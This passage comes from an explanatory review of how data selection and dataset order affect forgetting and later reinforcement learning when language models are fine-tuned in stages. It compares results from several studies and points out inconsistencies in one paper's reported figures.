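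The paper doesn't give the weights or test the terms separately, so it can't show which ones help. The third term also gives LHAS information about likely future tasks that the other rules don't have. LHAS had less forgetting than plain diversity, 3.9 against 4.3, but the difference could be chance, since both figures have a standard deviation of 0.4 over three runs.

A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't make clear what the researchers trained. They describe the model only as "an 8B-class open LLM" and list "candidate datasets", such as "OpenHermes or UltraChat", without saying which they used. They also describe how the "intended implementation" measures progress, and the caption of the main results table refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics". These descriptions would fit a simulation or a planned experiment at least as well as completed training runs. The standard deviations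 may not come from completed runs either, so they are a poor guide to how much the LLaMA3-8B results might vary by chance.

The "myopia gap" column in the results also doesn't match its definition, which is the size of the change in a rule's rank between short-term and long-term evaluation, divided by six when there are seven rules. Selection by quality ranks fifth on both the current score and the paper's long-horizon score, so its gap should be 0, but the table gives 0.36. LHAS rises from fourth to first, so its gap should be 0.5, not the 0.10 in the table. The results are best treated as an illustration of the hypothesis until someone repeats the comparison with a named model and datasets.

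### Better after one stage, worse after the next

Kang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, from hundreds of trained models and more than a million GPU-hours. They tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked math solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than tuning on random ones, but led to significantly lower final scores.

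Repeating examples had a similar effect. In one comparison, a Llama model tuned on varied, unrepeated examples was 5% behind one tuned on repeated examples before reinforcement learning, and 5.9% ahead afterwards. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

For Llama, the score after tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, was a better predictor. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first scores higher on a single attempt, 50% against 40%, but the second has a Pass@64 of almost 100%. The second model has more room to improve, because this kind of reinforcement learning can learn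 from a problem only when at least one answer is correct. When the researchers compared training sets on Llama, the rank correlation with final performance was 0.94 for Pass@64 and 0.69 for the ordinary score. On Mistral, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.70.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that models that scored higher after tuning could end up well behind lower-scoring ones after identical reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the tuning text and the text the model writes during reinforcement learning. But the short solutions that did badly in Kang and colleagues' experiments were relatively close to what the model already wrote. Training on such text can reduce forgetting but may not be the best preparation for learning something harder.

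Kang and colleagues taught math in both stages of their experiments. They showed that a dataset can raise scores now and leave less room for improvement later, but they didn't test whether a narrow choice of math examples makes code harder to learn.

### How much does dataset order matter?

A developer who has several datasets in advance can also choose the order of training. In InsCL, Wang and colleagues ranked their 16 task groups by how well a specialist model scored on each, treating high-scoring groups as easy. Their easy-to-hard order started with classification and ended with mathematics. The table gives the average relative gain for this order, its reverse and one random order.

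| Method | Hard to easy | Random order | Easy to hard | Easy-to-hard advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 73.8% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 13.8 points |
| Random replay | 88.0% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 7.2 points |
| InsCL | 90.5% | 94.4% | 96.2% | 5.7 points |

Without replay, reversing the order changed the result by slightly more than 12.9 points, which was InsCL's average improvement over no replay. Random replay roughly halved the effect of order.

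Part of the gap may come from how relative gain is averaged. The first task counts at every later stage and makes up about a fifth of the average, while the last task never counts. The easy-to-hard result therefore depends mostly on easy tasks and the hard-to-easy result on hard ones, and a model may forget one kind more easily than the other.

Other studies favor the opposite order. *GRID* (2025) found less forgetting with hard tasks first in prompt tuning, which trains a small set of input vectors instead of the model's weights. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (Tang, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) also favors starting with complex tasks. Its automatic method places similar tasks next to each other and avoids ending with one likely to interfere with the others. The study divided the eight tasks in the TRACE benchmark into two groups of four and trained a separate adapter on each group.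 In one group, the chosen order had a final average of 33.9, compared with 25.9 and 27.8 for two random orders. In the other, the gap was much smaller, with 55.8 for the chosen order and 54.9 and 54.0 for the random ones. Four tasks can be arranged in 24 ways, so two random orders are a small sample.

The task trained last often has an advantage, regardless of its difficulty. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in one order and then in reverse.

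| Task | Before tuning | Specialist | Trained first | Trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a customer's intent | 89.7 | 99.5 | 25.9 | 98.9 |
| Writing a chatbot response | 29.4 | 42.3 | 27.4 | 42.4 |

Whichever task came first, the model finished with a lower score on it than before any tuning. Training with LoRA instead of updating every weight raised the final intent score from 25.9 to 78.6 in the original order. Laskar and colleagues suggest putting a critical task last, although this can hurt the others. In contrast, *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that putting the main task first could give a better result on mental-health text.

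Order doesn't always matter this much. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) used a method that routes inputs to different adapters to train an image-and-text model on 34 datasets. It tried three dataset orders, and the results barely changed. If each dataset has its own adapter, later training can't overwrite earlier adapters. In *CLASS-IT* (2025), the order of two instruction datasets also seemed to matter little for small models, though the datasets differed in size.

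Theoretical papers don't agree on a single rule for ordering tasks either. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) finds that keeping similar tasks close together reduces forgetting, while *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) finds benefits from moving between dissimilar ones. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) recommends starting with the least typical task and ending with the most typical. This fits the recovery of LLaVA's Chinese skill, since training on related material can revive an earlier ability. Under that rule, Firefly, the only entirely Chinese dataset in the LLaMA3-8B stream, might have been better placed near the beginning than at the end.

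### Why one order is weak evidence

When a model is trained on datasets in only one order, the effect of each dataset can't be separated from the effect of its position. In Laskar and colleagues' experiments, the first order suggested that intent classification was fragile and chatbot responses were robust, but the reverse order suggested the opposite.

The training order can also change how methods rank. In InsCL, replaying the instructions closest to cluster centers was slightly better than random replay in two orders but 1.3 points worse in the third. The differences were larger in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets and measured how often attacks got it to produce harmful answers. When SQuAD, a reading dataset, came last, attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time with random selection and 15.5% with a method that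 penalizes changes to important weights. When SQuAD came second, the rates were 15.5% with random selection and 12.8% with the other method.

In both orders, selecting examples with moderate gradients kept the attack rate at or below 1%. It also gave better task scores than random selection. Gradient-based selection therefore doesn't have to damage earlier abilities. It appears to do so in Yang and colleagues' table, but the rule there favors large gradients or gradients close to those of the current batch.

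The LLaMA3-8B experiment tested only one of the 120 possible orders of its five datasets. Random selection reduced forgetting by 12.5 points, a large enough effect that it would probably reduce forgetting to some extent in many other orders. Balancing across skills reduced it by a further 3.3 points, but that gain is less certain to appear in other orders.

### When to choose only for the present stage

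Yang and colleagues consider it reasonable to select data only for the current stage if the developer won't update the model again, or if the next update will be very similar. Doing so is also reasonable if the developer retrains from the base model each time or keeps a separate adapter for each dataset, because the next stage starts from weights that the current choice hasn't changed.

Keeping all the old data makes a narrow selection easier to correct, because later rounds can use the examples it left out. LITE-Adapt-∞ permanently deletes most of its pool, so a poor selection is harder to undo.

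When future tasks are uncertain, Yang and colleagues recommend reserving part of the budget for examples that don't have the highest immediate scores. They also suggest testing selection rules on a later stage. A developer could tune one copy of the model with each rule, briefly train every copy on a likely next dataset, and compare how quickly they learn it and what they forget.
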